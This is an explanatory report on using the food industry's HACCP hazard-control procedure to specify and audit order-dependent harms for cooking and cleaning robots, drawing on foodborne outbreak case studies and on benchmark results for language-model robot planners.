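# Using food safety hazard control (HACCP) to specify and audit sequence-dependent harms for household and service robots

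## What HACCP is and what it might offer robots

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) is a procedure food companies and their regulators use to keep food from making people ill. A company maps its process, identifies where something dangerous could enter or survive in the food, sets measurable limits at the few steps where control matters most, and keeps records for inspectors to read later. Microbiologists and engineers devised it for the American space programme around 1960. HACCP may also suit robots that cook, clean or serve, because some of the harm they can do depends on the order or timing of their steps.

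A robot is making chicken and a salad. It cuts raw chicken on a board, slides the pieces into a pan, then cuts lettuce on the same board with the same knife. It cooks the chicken through, tips the lettuce into a bowl, washes the board and serves. Every action succeeds, but whoever eats the salad may still fall ill with *Campylobacter*, a gut bacterium. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Scientific Criteria to Ensure Safe Food* (2003) reports that some studies found it on over 80 per cent of chicken parts on sale. Cooking killed the bacteria in the chicken, but the lettuce was served raw, with any bacteria it had picked up from the board and knife.

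Now suppose the robot cuts the lettuce first and the chicken second. The two runs contain the same actions, and both end with cooked chicken, cut lettuce in a bowl and a clean board. Checking each action separately would therefore give both runs the same result, and so would checking the final state, unless that check included a bacterial count of the lettuce. The runs differ in their contact history, the record of what has touched what and what the robot has cleaned since. Contamination from a dirty board is one class of sequence-dependent harm, which comes from the order or timing of steps and can't be seen in any single step.

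People make the same mistake of looking at the end of a process and missing the middle. In 2001 a US federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Agriculture could not close a meat-grinding plant that had failed a *Salmonella* standard three times in a row, reasoning in part that normal cooking destroys the bacterium. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council objected that the law behind the ruling took no account of what happens in a kitchen, where bacteria pass readily from raw meat to other food and cause illness even if someone later cooks the meat.

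### Why testing the finished food was not enough

Food companies also once relied on testing the finished product. *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009) describes how Pillsbury, an American food company, joined the space programme as a contractor in 1959 to make cube-sized foods for astronauts. Paul Lachance of NASA set strict limits on disease-causing bacteria. Lachance, the Pillsbury microbiologist Howard Bauman and scientists at the US Army's Natick laboratories soon found that showing the food met those limits required testing so much of it that little was left to eat.

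If a share *p* of the packs in a batch is contaminated and an inspector tests *n* packs at random, the chance that every test misses the contamination is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Zwietering (2020), in *Microbiological Testing and Performance of Sampling Plans*, applies this formula to a batch of 100,000 packs, of which 1,000 are contaminated. With thirty tests, the batch passes with probability 0.74. The table gives more values from the same formula and the number of tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one contaminated pack.

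| Share contaminated | Chance that 5 tests all miss | Chance that 30 tests all miss | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.04 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.21 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.74 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.97 | 2,995 |

Testing a pack of food destroys it. Zwietering considers it a misconception that any realistic sampling scheme can show that a batch is free of a pathogen.

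A robot maker who swabbed finished salads would face the same odds. If one salad in a hundred carried bacteria from the chicken, thirty swabs would probably all come back clean, which would prove little. But a robot also keeps a log, and reading it destroys nothing, so the maker could check every run instead of a sample. The statistical half of the argument is therefore weaker for robots, provided that the log records contact history. An entry that says only "cut lettuce: success" doesn't show whether the lettuce was contaminated.

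NASA's solution came from hardware engineering. According to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, the Apollo Program Office began issuing reliability guidelines to all its contractors in 1963. These drew in part on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a military method in which engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace the effects of each failure. The guidelines were meant for spacecraft, but NASA counted food as mission-critical, so Lachance and Bauman had to apply them to food as well. The two settled on three principles: look for the points in the process where a hazard could enter, work out how to control it at each point, and monitor those points with frequent measurements. NASA required meticulous records of all of this. *HACCP is dead*, from the Institute of Food Technologists (IFT), notes that the planners excluded foods for which they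 could find no adequate control point.

### From a space contract into law

Pillsbury presented the system at a national conference on food protection in Denver in April 1971, but little happened. That summer, canned soup made by Bon Vivant caused two deaths from botulism. Food Safety News' *HACCP* reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not had an inspector in the plant for four years. The FDA asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors, and in September 1972 they spent eleven days in the classroom and ten days evaluating canning plants. The first HACCP regulations, for low-acid canned food, followed in 1973 according to Stier and Sperber, or in 1974 according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's guide *Introduction to Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2023).

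For two decades, canned food was the only food sector in the United States under such rules. In 1993, hamburgers contaminated with a dangerous strain of *E. coli* at the Jack in the Box restaurant chain sickened nearly 700 people and killed four children. The Department of Agriculture put meat and poultry under HACCP in 1996, and the FDA did the same for seafood and, from 2001, for juice. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 extended HACCP-like duties, under another name, to the remaining food producers that must register with the FDA. The last of these producers became subject to the duties in 2018.

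HACCP spread internationally through the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards for the UN's food and health agencies. The Commission adopted HACCP guidelines in 1993 and revised them in 1997 and 2003. In 2020 it moved them from an annex into the main text of its hygiene code, and in 2022 it added tools for choosing control points. The European Union brought HACCP principles into general hygiene law in 1993 with Directive 93/43/EEC. Since 1 January 2006, Regulation 852/2004 has required every food business beyond primary production, including restaurants, to maintain permanent procedures based on those principles.

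American HACCP rules tended to follow outbreaks, so their adoption is good evidence that regulators trusted HACCP when the public was frightened. It is much weaker evidence that HACCP reduced illness, which has to be tested with separate data.

### The procedure as it stands

The 2022 edition of Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969) contains the current HACCP rules. It defines a hazard as a biological, chemical or physical agent in food with the potential to harm health, such as *Salmonella* or a metal splinter from a broken blade. A hazard is significant if it is reasonably likely to occur at an unacceptable level without control, and if control is essential given how people will use the food. Because neither definition covers acts or the order in which they happen, anyone applying HACCP to a robot that mops a stair just before someone comes down it would first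 have to broaden the definition of a hazard.

Before a business adopts HACCP, it must have a prerequisite programme in place, which covers general hygiene, maintenance and training. HACCP will not work without it. Stier and Sperber attribute most food safety failures at companies with HACCP to faults in the prerequisite programme, especially in sanitary design and cleaning.

HACCP adds critical control points (CCPs) on top of that. A CCP is a step at which the business applies a measure essential for controlling a significant hazard. Cooking the chicken is the standard example. Each CCP has a critical limit, a measurable or observable criterion that separates acceptable from unacceptable; for cooking, it is usually a temperature and a time. Missing the limit is a deviation and requires corrective action, which means restoring control and dealing with the affected food.

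HACCP also distinguishes validation from verification. Validation is evidence that a control, if carried out properly, controls the hazard, for example that heating food to a given temperature for a given time kills enough bacteria. Verification means checks, beyond routine monitoring, that the controls are working as intended, such as calibrating the thermometer or auditing the records. Surak (2021), in *Codex Principles of Food Hygiene 3.0*, places validation before a process is fully running and verification during or after it. Neither term refers to mathematical proof, which computer scientists call formal verification.

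The Codex text has twelve steps. The first five are preparatory, and each of the other seven applies one of HACCP's seven principles.

1. Assemble a team with the right mix of knowledge, and decide which products and processes the plan covers.
2. Describe the product: ingredients, treatment, packaging, storage, shelf life.
3. Describe who will eat it and how, including uses the maker did not intend.
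4. Draw a flow diagram, a map of every step in order, with its inputs and any rework.
5. Compare the diagram with the real process, at all stages and hours of operation, and correct it.
6. List the hazards at each step, decide which are significant, and consider how to control them (principle 1).
7. Choose the critical control points (principle 2).
8. Set critical limits for each, with evidence that they work (principle 3).
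9. Set up monitoring that can detect a deviation in time to isolate the food (principle 4).
10. Write down in advance what to do about a deviation (principle 5).
11. Validate the whole plan before using it, then set up verification (principle 6).
12. Document the procedures and keep the records (principle 7).

The salad example complicates this scheme. In a food business, washing the board between chicken and lettuce would normally fall under the prerequisite programme. Codex Alimentarius treats cleaning surfaces that touch ready-to-eat food as a hygiene practice that needs extra attention, but does not require a critical limit for it. A robot plan that closely copied food practice might therefore put its tightest control on the cooking, which went well, and leave the step that caused the harm to general hygiene practices.

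### Robots in homes and kitchens

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a robot body, in the physical world or in a simulation of it. In one common design, a model that takes in language and camera images breaks a request such as "make a salad" into short instructions, and a second model turns each instruction into movements of the arms and hands. Other systems go from the request and the images to movement without writing out a plan. In some robots now on sale, a remote operator makes many of the decisions. These differences matter for controlling the order of a robot's actions, because someone can check a written plan before the robot moves, but without one they can check only the record of what it did.

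The market for home robots is still young in late 2026. NEO, a humanoid from 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected it to reach American homes towards the end of the year, with human operators steering it at first. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that it was on sale by October and that an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it. Its hands have touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that it needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

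Chinese makers are moving quickly too. UBTECH had 11,000 orders for its first full-sized consumer humanoid before it delivered any, according to TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026). GigaAI has put a first batch of 100 SeeLight S1 robots into household testing. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes one in a model apartment in Wuhan that, when asked for breakfast, fetched bread, microwaved fried chicken and served the meal in under eight minutes. It also cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher, so its grippers touched both food and dirty plates. *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) covers the launch of R-noid, a wheeled humanoid for commercial kitchens and warehouses that packs orders and loads boxes using AI from the company Physical Intelligence.

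Household and service robots need temporal requirements, which are rules about how events follow one another. For example, after cutting raw meat, a robot must wash the board before cutting anything that people will eat raw. Somebody has to find, or "elicit", these requirements before a programmer can write them down, and somebody has to audit whether the robot followed them. HACCP does something close to both for food. The question is whether that makes it a tested method for eliciting and auditing temporal requirements, or only a useful analogy.

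HACCP was itself adapted from spacecraft hardware to food, which gives some encouragement for adapting it to robots. The obstacle is that HACCP plans came to be written for particular products and production lines. Bauman wrote that the new system "would require a hazard analysis on each product and each line", and General Mills keeps separate plans for three plants that make the same cereal. A household robot has no production line, and it works in homes, where HACCP has the least evidence of success. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Role of Microbiological Criteria* traced the vast majority of foodborne disease to mishandling in food service and homes, but FAO finds that mostly large companies apply HACCP. Stier and Sperber also doubt that decisive factory controls, such as pasteurisation, can work at the table end of the food chain. To count as tested for robots, HACCP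 would need a track record in small kitchens and some evidence that a team using it on a robot finds hazards in the order of actions that other teams miss.

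## How the order and timing of steps cause harm

A team looking for hazards in the order of a robot's actions can start from the list food investigators use. *Conducting Environmental Assessments During Foodborne Illness Investigations* (2025), from AFDO, an American association of food officials, sorts the causes of outbreaks into three groups: contamination (how a pathogen got into the food), proliferation (how it multiplied there) and survival (how it lived through a step meant to kill it).

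That classification suits someone who has the leftovers and wants to know what happened to them. A robot's designer has to decide what a record of the run must contain for the mistake to be detectable. Classified by what the record must contain, the harms fall into five groups: contamination carried forward by contact, a control undone later, a control applied too late, time that adds up over several steps, and a missing earlier step. One outbreak can belong to two groups.

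### Contamination carried forward by contact

In September 1994, people in Minnesota and then across the United States fell ill with *Salmonella* after eating Schwan's ice cream. The plant made it from a base mix that was pasteurised before being delivered in tanker trailers, some of which had just carried raw liquid egg. Hennessy, Hedberg and colleagues estimated in *A national outbreak of Salmonella enteritidis infections from ice cream* that 224,000 people became ill, 6.6 per cent of those who ate the ice cream. Outbreak Database's *1994 Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Enteritidis Infections Linked to Schwan's Ice Cream* lists 593 confirmed cases.

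Nobody pasteurised the mix again after its journey in the tanker, so any contamination it picked up there went into the ice cream (Chugh, 1996, *Salmonella Outbreak from Ice Cream*). Vought and Tatini (1998), in *Salmonella enteritidis contamination of ice cream associated with a 1994 multistate outbreak*, estimated that the ice cream contained only 0.004 to 0.46 bacteria per gram, or at most 46 in a 100-gram portion. They counted the bacteria 14 weeks after production, when some may have died.

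The investigators relied on contact history to trace the route of contamination, because swabbing did not reveal it. Hennessy and colleagues took 204 samples from the tankers and 157 from the plant, and all were negative. Only 8 of 266 ice cream products grew the bacterium. The best evidence came from comparing how different batches had travelled. Ice cream linked to illness contained more mix that had gone into a tanker straight after an egg load (P = 0.02). That is circumstantial, but Chugh adds that the likelihood of illness rose with the share of such mix in the product. The investigators' remedy was to use dedicated containers for food that will not be pasteurised again, which makes the order of loads irrelevant.

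In a real case similar to the salad example in the previous section, a cook at an Oklahoma restaurant in 1996 cut up raw chicken for dinner and then prepared salads, lasagne and sandwiches for lunch. *Outbreak of Campylobacter Enteritis Associated with Cross-Contamination of Food*, a report from the CDC, the US public health agency, covers 25 people who ate there. Fourteen fell ill, and all fourteen had eaten lettuce, compared with four of the eleven who stayed well. The kitchen had a proper bleach solution, but investigators could not establish whether the cook had cleaned the countertop after cutting the chicken. The cook also repeatedly dried both hands on a towel worn at the waist. As few as 500 *Campylobacter* bacteria can cause illness, and one drop of raw chicken juice can easily contain that many.

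*Observational Study of the Impact of a Food Safety Intervention* (2022) measured how often bacteria from raw chicken reached a salad prepared during the same session. The 300 participants, who all normally washed their poultry, cooked chicken thighs carrying a harmless tracer bacterium and made a salad. About half had received e-mails advising against washing, and 93 per cent of that group left the chicken unwashed, compared with 39 per cent of the others. In the group without advice, the tracer was found on the lettuce of 31 per cent of those who didn't wash the chicken and 26 per cent of those who did. Among people who received the advice and followed it, the figure was 15 per cent. Skipping the washing step was therefore not enough to prevent contamination, and the researchers suspected that hands had carried bacteria to the lettuce.

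To detect this class of harm, a robot needs a contact history for every surface, tool and gripper, and it must trace contamination through chains of contact such as chicken, gripper, towel, gripper, lettuce. A log entry reading "cleaned" is weak evidence by itself that a surface is free of contamination. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reports that 14 per cent of participants in an observational study still had bacteria in the sink after trying to clean it. Codex Alimentarius distinguishes cleaning, which removes dirt and food residue, from disinfection, which reduces the number of living microbes, so a useful log would record which was done. USDA also has a rule that concerns only order, advising people to prepare salads and other uncooked foods before they touch raw meat.

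A household robot can create a similar hazard if it wipes a bathroom surface with bleach and then applies an acidic descaler, because the residues can react and release chlorine gas. As with the chicken and lettuce, the danger depends on what last touched the surface and whether anyone has rinsed it since. But chlorine forms whichever product goes on first, while chicken and lettuce are dangerous only if the chicken comes first. People nearby may also smell the gas at once, whereas the Oklahoma customers fell ill a median of three days after lunch.

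### A control undone later

The Schwan's mix was safe when it left the pasteuriser but was contaminated in the tanker, so that outbreak is also an example of harm caused by the order of steps. A robot must keep a record for a dirty cutting board, but when food has already been treated, it must also keep a record for the food that lists everything that has touched it since.

A factory in Jarratt, Virginia, shows how long such a fault can go unseen. It made ready-to-eat meats, which people eat without further cooking, for the American company Boar's Head. The *Review of the Boar’s Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), by FSIS, the federal meat inspectorate, links the factory's liverwurst to 61 illnesses in 2024. Sixty people went to hospital and ten died. Inspectors had recorded meat residue from the previous day's production on equipment, and condensation dripping onto exposed product.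 Of the 81 samples FSIS took at the factory in July, the only positive came from a pallet jack, a device for lifting and moving pallets, which travelled through both the raw and the ready-to-eat areas.

FSIS says the sanitation failures may have contributed, and the jack's positive test does not prove that it contaminated the liverwurst. But the mechanism is well understood. *Listeria* grows at temperatures as low as 1 °C, so a few cells that reach cooked meat can multiply in the refrigerator. The plant relied on sanitation alone to control *Listeria* and did not treat the cooked meat to kill any that landed on it or slow its growth.

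A related outbreak in England affected people who ate home-delivered meals cooked and chilled in a factory. Food Safety Magazine reports no new cases after March 2025, but *Listeria* species kept turning up in one of the factory's lifts. Lifts and pallet jacks carry things between zones that should stay separate, as do the wheels and grippers of a mobile robot that works in both the bathroom and the kitchen.

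To catch this class of harm, software needs to record that food is "cooked, and nothing unclean has touched it since". Software often stores only "cooked" and treats it as permanently true, so it misses later contamination.

Food contamination is similar to a robot leaving a stair gate open, but harder to see. A robot might latch the gate to protect a toddler, open it ten minutes later to carry laundry upstairs, and leave it open. The log would still contain a successful "close gate". Closing the gate again would fully restore the protection, and a camera could show that the gate was open, whereas liverwurst looks the same before and after contamination.

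### A control applied too late

On 31 March 2000, a block of ice fell through a roof at a Snow Brand dairy factory in Taiki, in northern Japan. Snow Brand was then Japan's largest dairy manufacturer. Meltwater shorted the electrics and the whole factory lost power for about three hours, then for about another hour in a planned cut during repairs. According to Snow Brand's accident report, milk sat without proper temperature control for about three and a half hours in the cream separation stage and about ten hours in a tank of recovered milk. *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that often reaches food from people's hands, multiplied and released a toxin. The company never determined in which of the two places the toxin formed.

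Staff used the milk the next day to make skimmed milk powder. On 4 April a routine check found too many bacteria in some of the powder. The factory passed the first 450 bags and set the rest aside to dissolve into a later batch, which it made on 10 April. That batch passed its bacterial tests. On 20 June, 278 bags of it reached a plant in Osaka, where workers turned it into low-fat milk and yoghurt drinks. The first complaint came on 27 June, and the health ministry eventually counted 14,849 people ill.

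The heating killed the bacteria but did not destroy the toxin. *Effect of Temperature on the Expression of Classical Enterotoxin Genes* explains that some staphylococcal toxins withstand pasteurisation and even temperatures above 100 °C. *Quantitative Analysis of Staphylococcus aureus in Skimmed Milk Powder by Real-Time PCR* (Ikeda, Tamate and colleagues, 2005) reports that the contaminated powder contained no living *S. aureus*, only its genes. The powder would therefore have passed a test for live bacteria, even though it made thousands of people ill. If the same milk had been heated before the power failed, and had not been contaminated afterwards, few bacteria would have been left to make the toxin.

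People at the factory thought heating would make the product safe. Nakao's *Mass Food Poisoning Caused by Snow Brand Dairy Products* reports that neither the plant manager nor the staff understood that the toxin stays poisonous after heating, although Snow Brand was among the first Japanese companies to obtain HACCP approval. Reprocessed old milk did not cause this outbreak, but a former driver described a similar belief about it, that "it would be all right since it would be sterilized", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tainted Milk Sours Regard for Vaunted Japanese Management*.

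Detecting the harm requires a mark on the food that no later step can remove and that passes to everything made from that food. Snow Brand had no such mark, and the Osaka plant's records listed the wrong factory as the source of the powder. In July, the company's analysts tested a bag of the 10 April batch and wrongly found it clean. They didn't know that it contained powder the factory had rejected. Snow Brand later admitted that knowing this might have led to more careful testing and an earlier answer. Osaka's city government announced on 18 August that it had found the toxin in powder from Taiki.

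Insulin is the closest household parallel. Suppose a robot leaves a delivery of insulin on a sunny windowsill all afternoon, then puts it in the refrigerator. The final state is correct, but heat may have damaged the insulin, and cooling it again does not restore it. The parallel is imperfect because spoiled insulin harms people by failing to treat them, whereas the milk poisoned them. The damage to insulin also builds up gradually, so this example is close to the next class.

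### Time that adds up over several steps

Cooking kills growing bacteria, but some species form dormant spores that can survive the heat. Among these, *Clostridium perfringens* is the usual cause of illness from large batches of meat. Cooking removes much of its competition and drives out oxygen, which it does not need. If the meat then cools slowly, the spores germinate and the bacteria multiply while it stays warm. Anyone who eats the meat swallows many live cells, which release their toxin in the gut.

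CDC's *Fatal Foodborne Clostridium perfringens Illness at a State Psychiatric Hospital* describes an outbreak at a Louisiana hospital in May 2010. Kitchen staff cooked chicken the day before serving it, put it in pans six inches deep and covered the pans with foil. Both the depth and the foil slowed the cooling. Staff first checked the temperature 16 hours later. During the 24 hours between cooking and serving, they took the chicken out of cooling three times for preparation, and they served it cold. Forty-two residents and twelve staff fell ill, and three of the residents died. All four samples of the chicken contained toxin-producing *C. perfringens*.

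Taking chicken out of a refrigerator to slice it might pass a safety check each time, but bacterial growth carries over from one time to the next. Suppose the bacteria double every 20 minutes while the meat is warm and stop growing when it is cold. Forty minutes out multiplies them by four, and three such periods multiply them by 64. In real food they can multiply more than this, because the middle of a deep pan stays warm long after someone puts it back.

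At a catered lunch in North Carolina in 2015, the time between cooking and serving was spread over even more steps. Rinsky, Berl and colleagues report in *Clostridium perfringens Gastroenteritis Outbreak Associated with a Catered Lunch* that the caterer cooked turkeys about ten hours ahead, put them in warming pans, plated individual portions and delivered them by car in several trips. The food spent up to eight hours in the pans or at ambient temperature, and nobody measured its temperature after cooking. Of the 58 guests who answered a survey, 44 had been ill.

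A robot has to track the total time each portion of food has spent in the temperature range where bacteria grow, across every step since cooking. It should keep counting when the food changes container or one batch is divided into forty plates. A timer that restarts with each task would have missed the problem in both outbreaks.

Paracetamol doses also add up. One dose is safe, but several within a day, some of them hidden in cold remedies, can damage the liver. A care robot that checked each request for tablets separately could approve them all. The body clears the drug over time, so yesterday's tablets matter less than today's, whereas chilling food stops bacteria from growing but doesn't remove those already there.

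Medicines may also have contributed to the Louisiana deaths. All three patients were taking drugs that can slow the gut and so delay removal of the toxin, and one was also given an anti-diarrhoeal drug on the evening after the meal. CDC considers the precise cause of that patient's death uncertain, and the patient lacked the bowel damage found in the other two. Still, a robot that hands out both meals and medicines could face hazards that neither its food log nor its medicine log would show on its own.

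### A missing earlier step

Bacteria on a melon are mostly on the rind. Cutting an unwashed melon carries some of them into the flesh, which people eat raw. Washing the melon after cutting it applies the control too late, because rinsing does little for the flesh. A skipped wash is harder to detect than a late one because it creates no log entry.

The case evidence here is thinner than for the other classes. *Melon-associated food poisoning in a day nursery* (Uchimura, Kishida and colleagues, 1998) traced a Japanese outbreak of *E. coli* O157, a strain that can cause severe illness, to melon. Bacteria from the patients and the fruit had matching biochemical traits and DNA patterns. This match identifies the food but can't show whether anyone washed the melon, or whether washing would have prevented the outbreak. Japan had 16 outbreaks of this kind with ten or more patients in 1996, and investigators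 identified the food in only three. In July of that year, the health ministry told large kitchens, including those in schools, to keep frozen samples of what they served for at least two weeks. Such samples help investigators find the contaminated food but show little about how the kitchen prepared it.

The robot must therefore record whether it washed each piece of produce before the first cut, and it needs a rule that requires the wash. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), which tests cooking plans in a simulated kitchen, handles this by marking vegetables as dirty from the start. An unwashed vegetable then contaminates any surface it touches, so software can detect the missed wash by tracking contact. Where the robot washes produce also matters, because washing lettuce in a sink that has just held raw chicken satisfies the rule but may still contaminate the lettuce.

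A pressure cooker is a weaker parallel to the sliced melon because its safeguards don't require any memory of earlier steps. Opening the lid without first releasing the steam can cause severe burns, so the missing step is just as important. But a robot can measure the pressure when it reaches for the lid, and many cookers lock until the pressure falls. Inspecting a sliced melon, by contrast, doesn't reveal whether someone washed it.

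### Which later steps repair the damage

The classes also differ in what a later step can correct, so a robot needs rules for when to create a warning and when it may delete one.

| Class | What the robot must remember | What removes the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination carried forward | Last contact and last cleaning of each surface, tool and gripper | Cleaning and disinfecting the surface; cooking food it has touched |
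| Control undone later | Everything that has touched the food since its treatment | Treating the food again |
| Control applied too late | Toxin that may have formed, and everything made from that food | Nothing: discard the food |
| Time that adds up | Total time at growth temperatures since cooking | Thorough reheating for *C. perfringens*; nothing for staphylococcal toxin |
| Missing earlier step | Whether the step came before the one that relied on it | For unwashed produce, thorough cooking |

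The repairs in the table are sufficient only if live bacteria are the sole problem. In the simulated kitchen that Lu and colleagues built, contamination counts as a failure only if the robot serves the food without cooking it afterwards. That rule gives the right answer for the Oklahoma lettuce but would give the wrong one for the Snow Brand milk, because the milk was heated after it was contaminated.

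The memory may also have to last a long time. In Oklahoma, a few hours would have covered the whole chain, and in Louisiana, about a day. At Snow Brand, 88 days passed between the power cut and the first complaint, and the milk went through two factories as powder. A household robot that cools a stew on Sunday and serves it on Wednesday needs a record that survives several other tasks, a recharge and perhaps a software update. A test that resets the kitchen before every task can't measure whether the robot keeps such a record.

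## How robot planners handle order, with and without written rules

A HACCP study produces a written plan, so it can help a robot only if written requirements make the robot safer. Researchers have tested this mainly on planners, the programs that turn a request into a list of actions. Most of the planners tested are large language models. Some tests give the planner no safety rules, some give a general reminder, and some give exact rules. One recent benchmark supplies both the rules and the contact history.

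### Cooking plans without hygiene rules

SIMMER, the simulated kitchen from the previous section, has 262 objects with recorded states such as "raw", "dirty" or "on", and 77 actions that change those states. Lu and colleagues built it from recipes on how-to websites, without images or physics. Six language models each wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks, which typically needed about 25 actions each. The models' instructions described the objects and actions in detail but contained no hygiene rules.

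Software then ran each plan line by line and counted two kinds of error. An immediate failure blocks a step, for example when the robot reaches for an egg while its only hand is holding a bowl. A latent failure lets the plan continue and shows its effect only later, for example when the robot cuts lettuce for a salad on a board that still has chicken juice on it. Lu and colleagues also class this contamination as irreversible, because no later step in making the salad removes the bacteria.

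| Model | Plans with any failure | Plans with a latent failure | Plans with an irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 87% | 56% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 83% | 32% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 89% | 29% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 100% | 52% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 99% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B (Alibaba) | 99% | 46% | 34% |

Contamination spread by contact caused the most latent failures. Other latent failures, such as leaving the oven on after the meal is ready, have little to do with order. Someone can still turn the oven off, so that failure is reversible. Failures like this probably explain why GPT-5.4 had the most plans with latent failures but the second fewest with irreversible ones. The last column is the better guide to sequence-dependent harm. Lu and colleagues ran these tests in March 2026, and stronger models have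 appeared since.

### Why feedback after each step did not help

A robot can plan one step at a time. In ReAct, a widely used method, the language model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next. When Lu and colleagues tried ReAct with GPT-5.4, immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 and irreversible ones from 0.55 to 0.76. Inner Monologue, another method that relies on feedback, had a similar effect, with 1.91 latent failures per plan.

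This kind of feedback exposes steps that the robot can't carry out, but cutting lettuce on a dirty board still counts as a success. Lu and colleagues add that replanning after a blocked step introduces extra actions, each of which could spread contamination. That is plausible, although the totals don't separate their effect from other causes. Whatever the cause, a robot can get better at recovering from visible errors while its food becomes less safe.

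### Adding rules to the instructions

Lu and colleagues also wrote longer instructions that tell the model to check every action before adding it to the plan. Some checks track the state of the kitchen: what the robot is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. Others are safety checks, in effect written hygiene rules, that name particular mistakes, including using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables without cleaning it in between. The table gives the average number of failures per plan when GPT-5.4 received each set of checks separately, and then both.

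| Instructions | Immediate failures | Latent failures | Irreversible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| With state tracking | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| With safety checks | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| With both | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

State tracking cut immediate failures by 61 per cent but did not reduce latent failures, probably because it covered hands, doors and switches and not what the cutting board had last touched. The safety checks halved latent failures.

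In one task with bacon, egg, bread and Parmesan, GPT-5.4 at first handled the raw bacon and then touched the bread with unwashed hands. With the full instructions, it prepared the bread and cheese before touching the bacon, as USDA advises, so it did not need to wash in between.

Some of the improvement may come from extra computation. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort with the basic instructions and at high effort with the full ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 used extended thinking only with the full ones. Latent failures fell by about 70 per cent in these two models and by between 16 and 26 per cent in the four models whose settings stayed the same. Those four may also be worse at following long instructions, so the effect of the rules alone on a leading model probably lies between these figures.

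The form of the rule may matter less than naming the mistake. GPT-5.4's latent failures fell to 0.64 per plan when it was shown a few examples of them, and to 0.40 when it reviewed a finished draft against a checklist that included food safety. But the same review raised Gemini 3 Flash's latent failures from 0.50 to 0.74 per plan, so a checklist that helps one model may not help another.

### Stated and unstated rules in other household tasks

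An earlier benchmark, *SafeMind* (2025), includes 498 tasks in which the user asks for three or four things in an unsafe order or in no particular order. The planner has to work out a safe order, such as filling a pot with water before switching on the stove. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 99.8 per cent of these tasks but kept to a safe order in 61.1 per cent. In another 750 tasks, the request stated a safety constraint, for example that oil must go into the pan within two steps of switching on the stove. GPT-4o met the constraints in 89.7 per cent of those. All seven models in the study did 15 to 29 percentage points better on the tasks with stated constraints.

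That gap doesn't measure the effect of writing a rule down, because the two sets contain different tasks. The stated constraints also include deadlines and forbidden states, not just order. GPT-4 judged whether each plan was safe, and it may have made more mistakes on one set than on the other.

*SafeMind* also reports a fairer comparison, although the same AI judge scored it. A planning system built on GPT-4o kept to a safe order in 54.5 per cent of the order tasks. When software looked up relevant written constraints and gave them to the system, the figure for the same kind of task rose to 72.6 per cent. The constraints came from 300 tasks kept out of the test. With further safety modules added, the score varied with what the constraints covered. It was about 65 per cent with constraints about other hazards, 70 per cent with constraints about order, and 78 per cent with an equal mix.

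The complete system obeyed 98 per cent of stated rules about which action must come first, but only 84 per cent of those that set a time window. The researchers attribute the gap partly to language models miscounting steps. A robot maker could avoid these errors by leaving the counting to a clock or an ordinary program.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran the same 161 simulated household tasks with different instructions and judged safety by the state of the simulated home. With a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3 per cent of the tasks, but only 33.8 per cent safely. With a list of the exact safety goals, it completed 67.5 per cent safely. When asked to identify the risks itself before planning, it completed 33.8 per cent safely, the same as with the general reminder, and only 53.8 per cent overall.

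Results on *IS-Bench* also depend on when a precaution is due. With only the general reminder, GPT-4o took 81.5 per cent of the precautions that should follow a risky step, such as turning off a stove after use. It took only 16.7 per cent of those that should come before one, such as wiping a dirty plate before putting an apple on it. Lu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a planner can often infer a later precaution from its list of past actions, but must examine the scene carefully to identify an earlier one. Many hygiene rules require a precaution before the risky step.

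Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPOC*, found a similar pattern in a harder setting, where a one-armed simulated robot has to search for objects before it can use them. OpenAI's o4-mini finished 28 per cent of tasks safely when the instructions stated the constraints and 1.3 per cent when they didn't, while GPT-5-mini finished 24 per cent and zero. Even with the constraints stated, both models failed to finish more than two-thirds of the tasks safely. The percentages are rough because the benchmark has only 25 tasks.

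One study gives little reason to expect that better planners will work out safety rules for themselves and make written ones unnecessary. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models without giving them the danger rules. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan in only 0.4 per cent of tasks, yet more than 28 per cent of its plans were dangerous. Among 18 open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to the share of workable plans, but fewer than 5 to the share that avoided danger. GPT-5 did best, avoiding danger in 81 per cent of tasks at its highest reasoning setting. These results cover only models from November 2025 or earlier, and many of the dangers had nothing to do with order.

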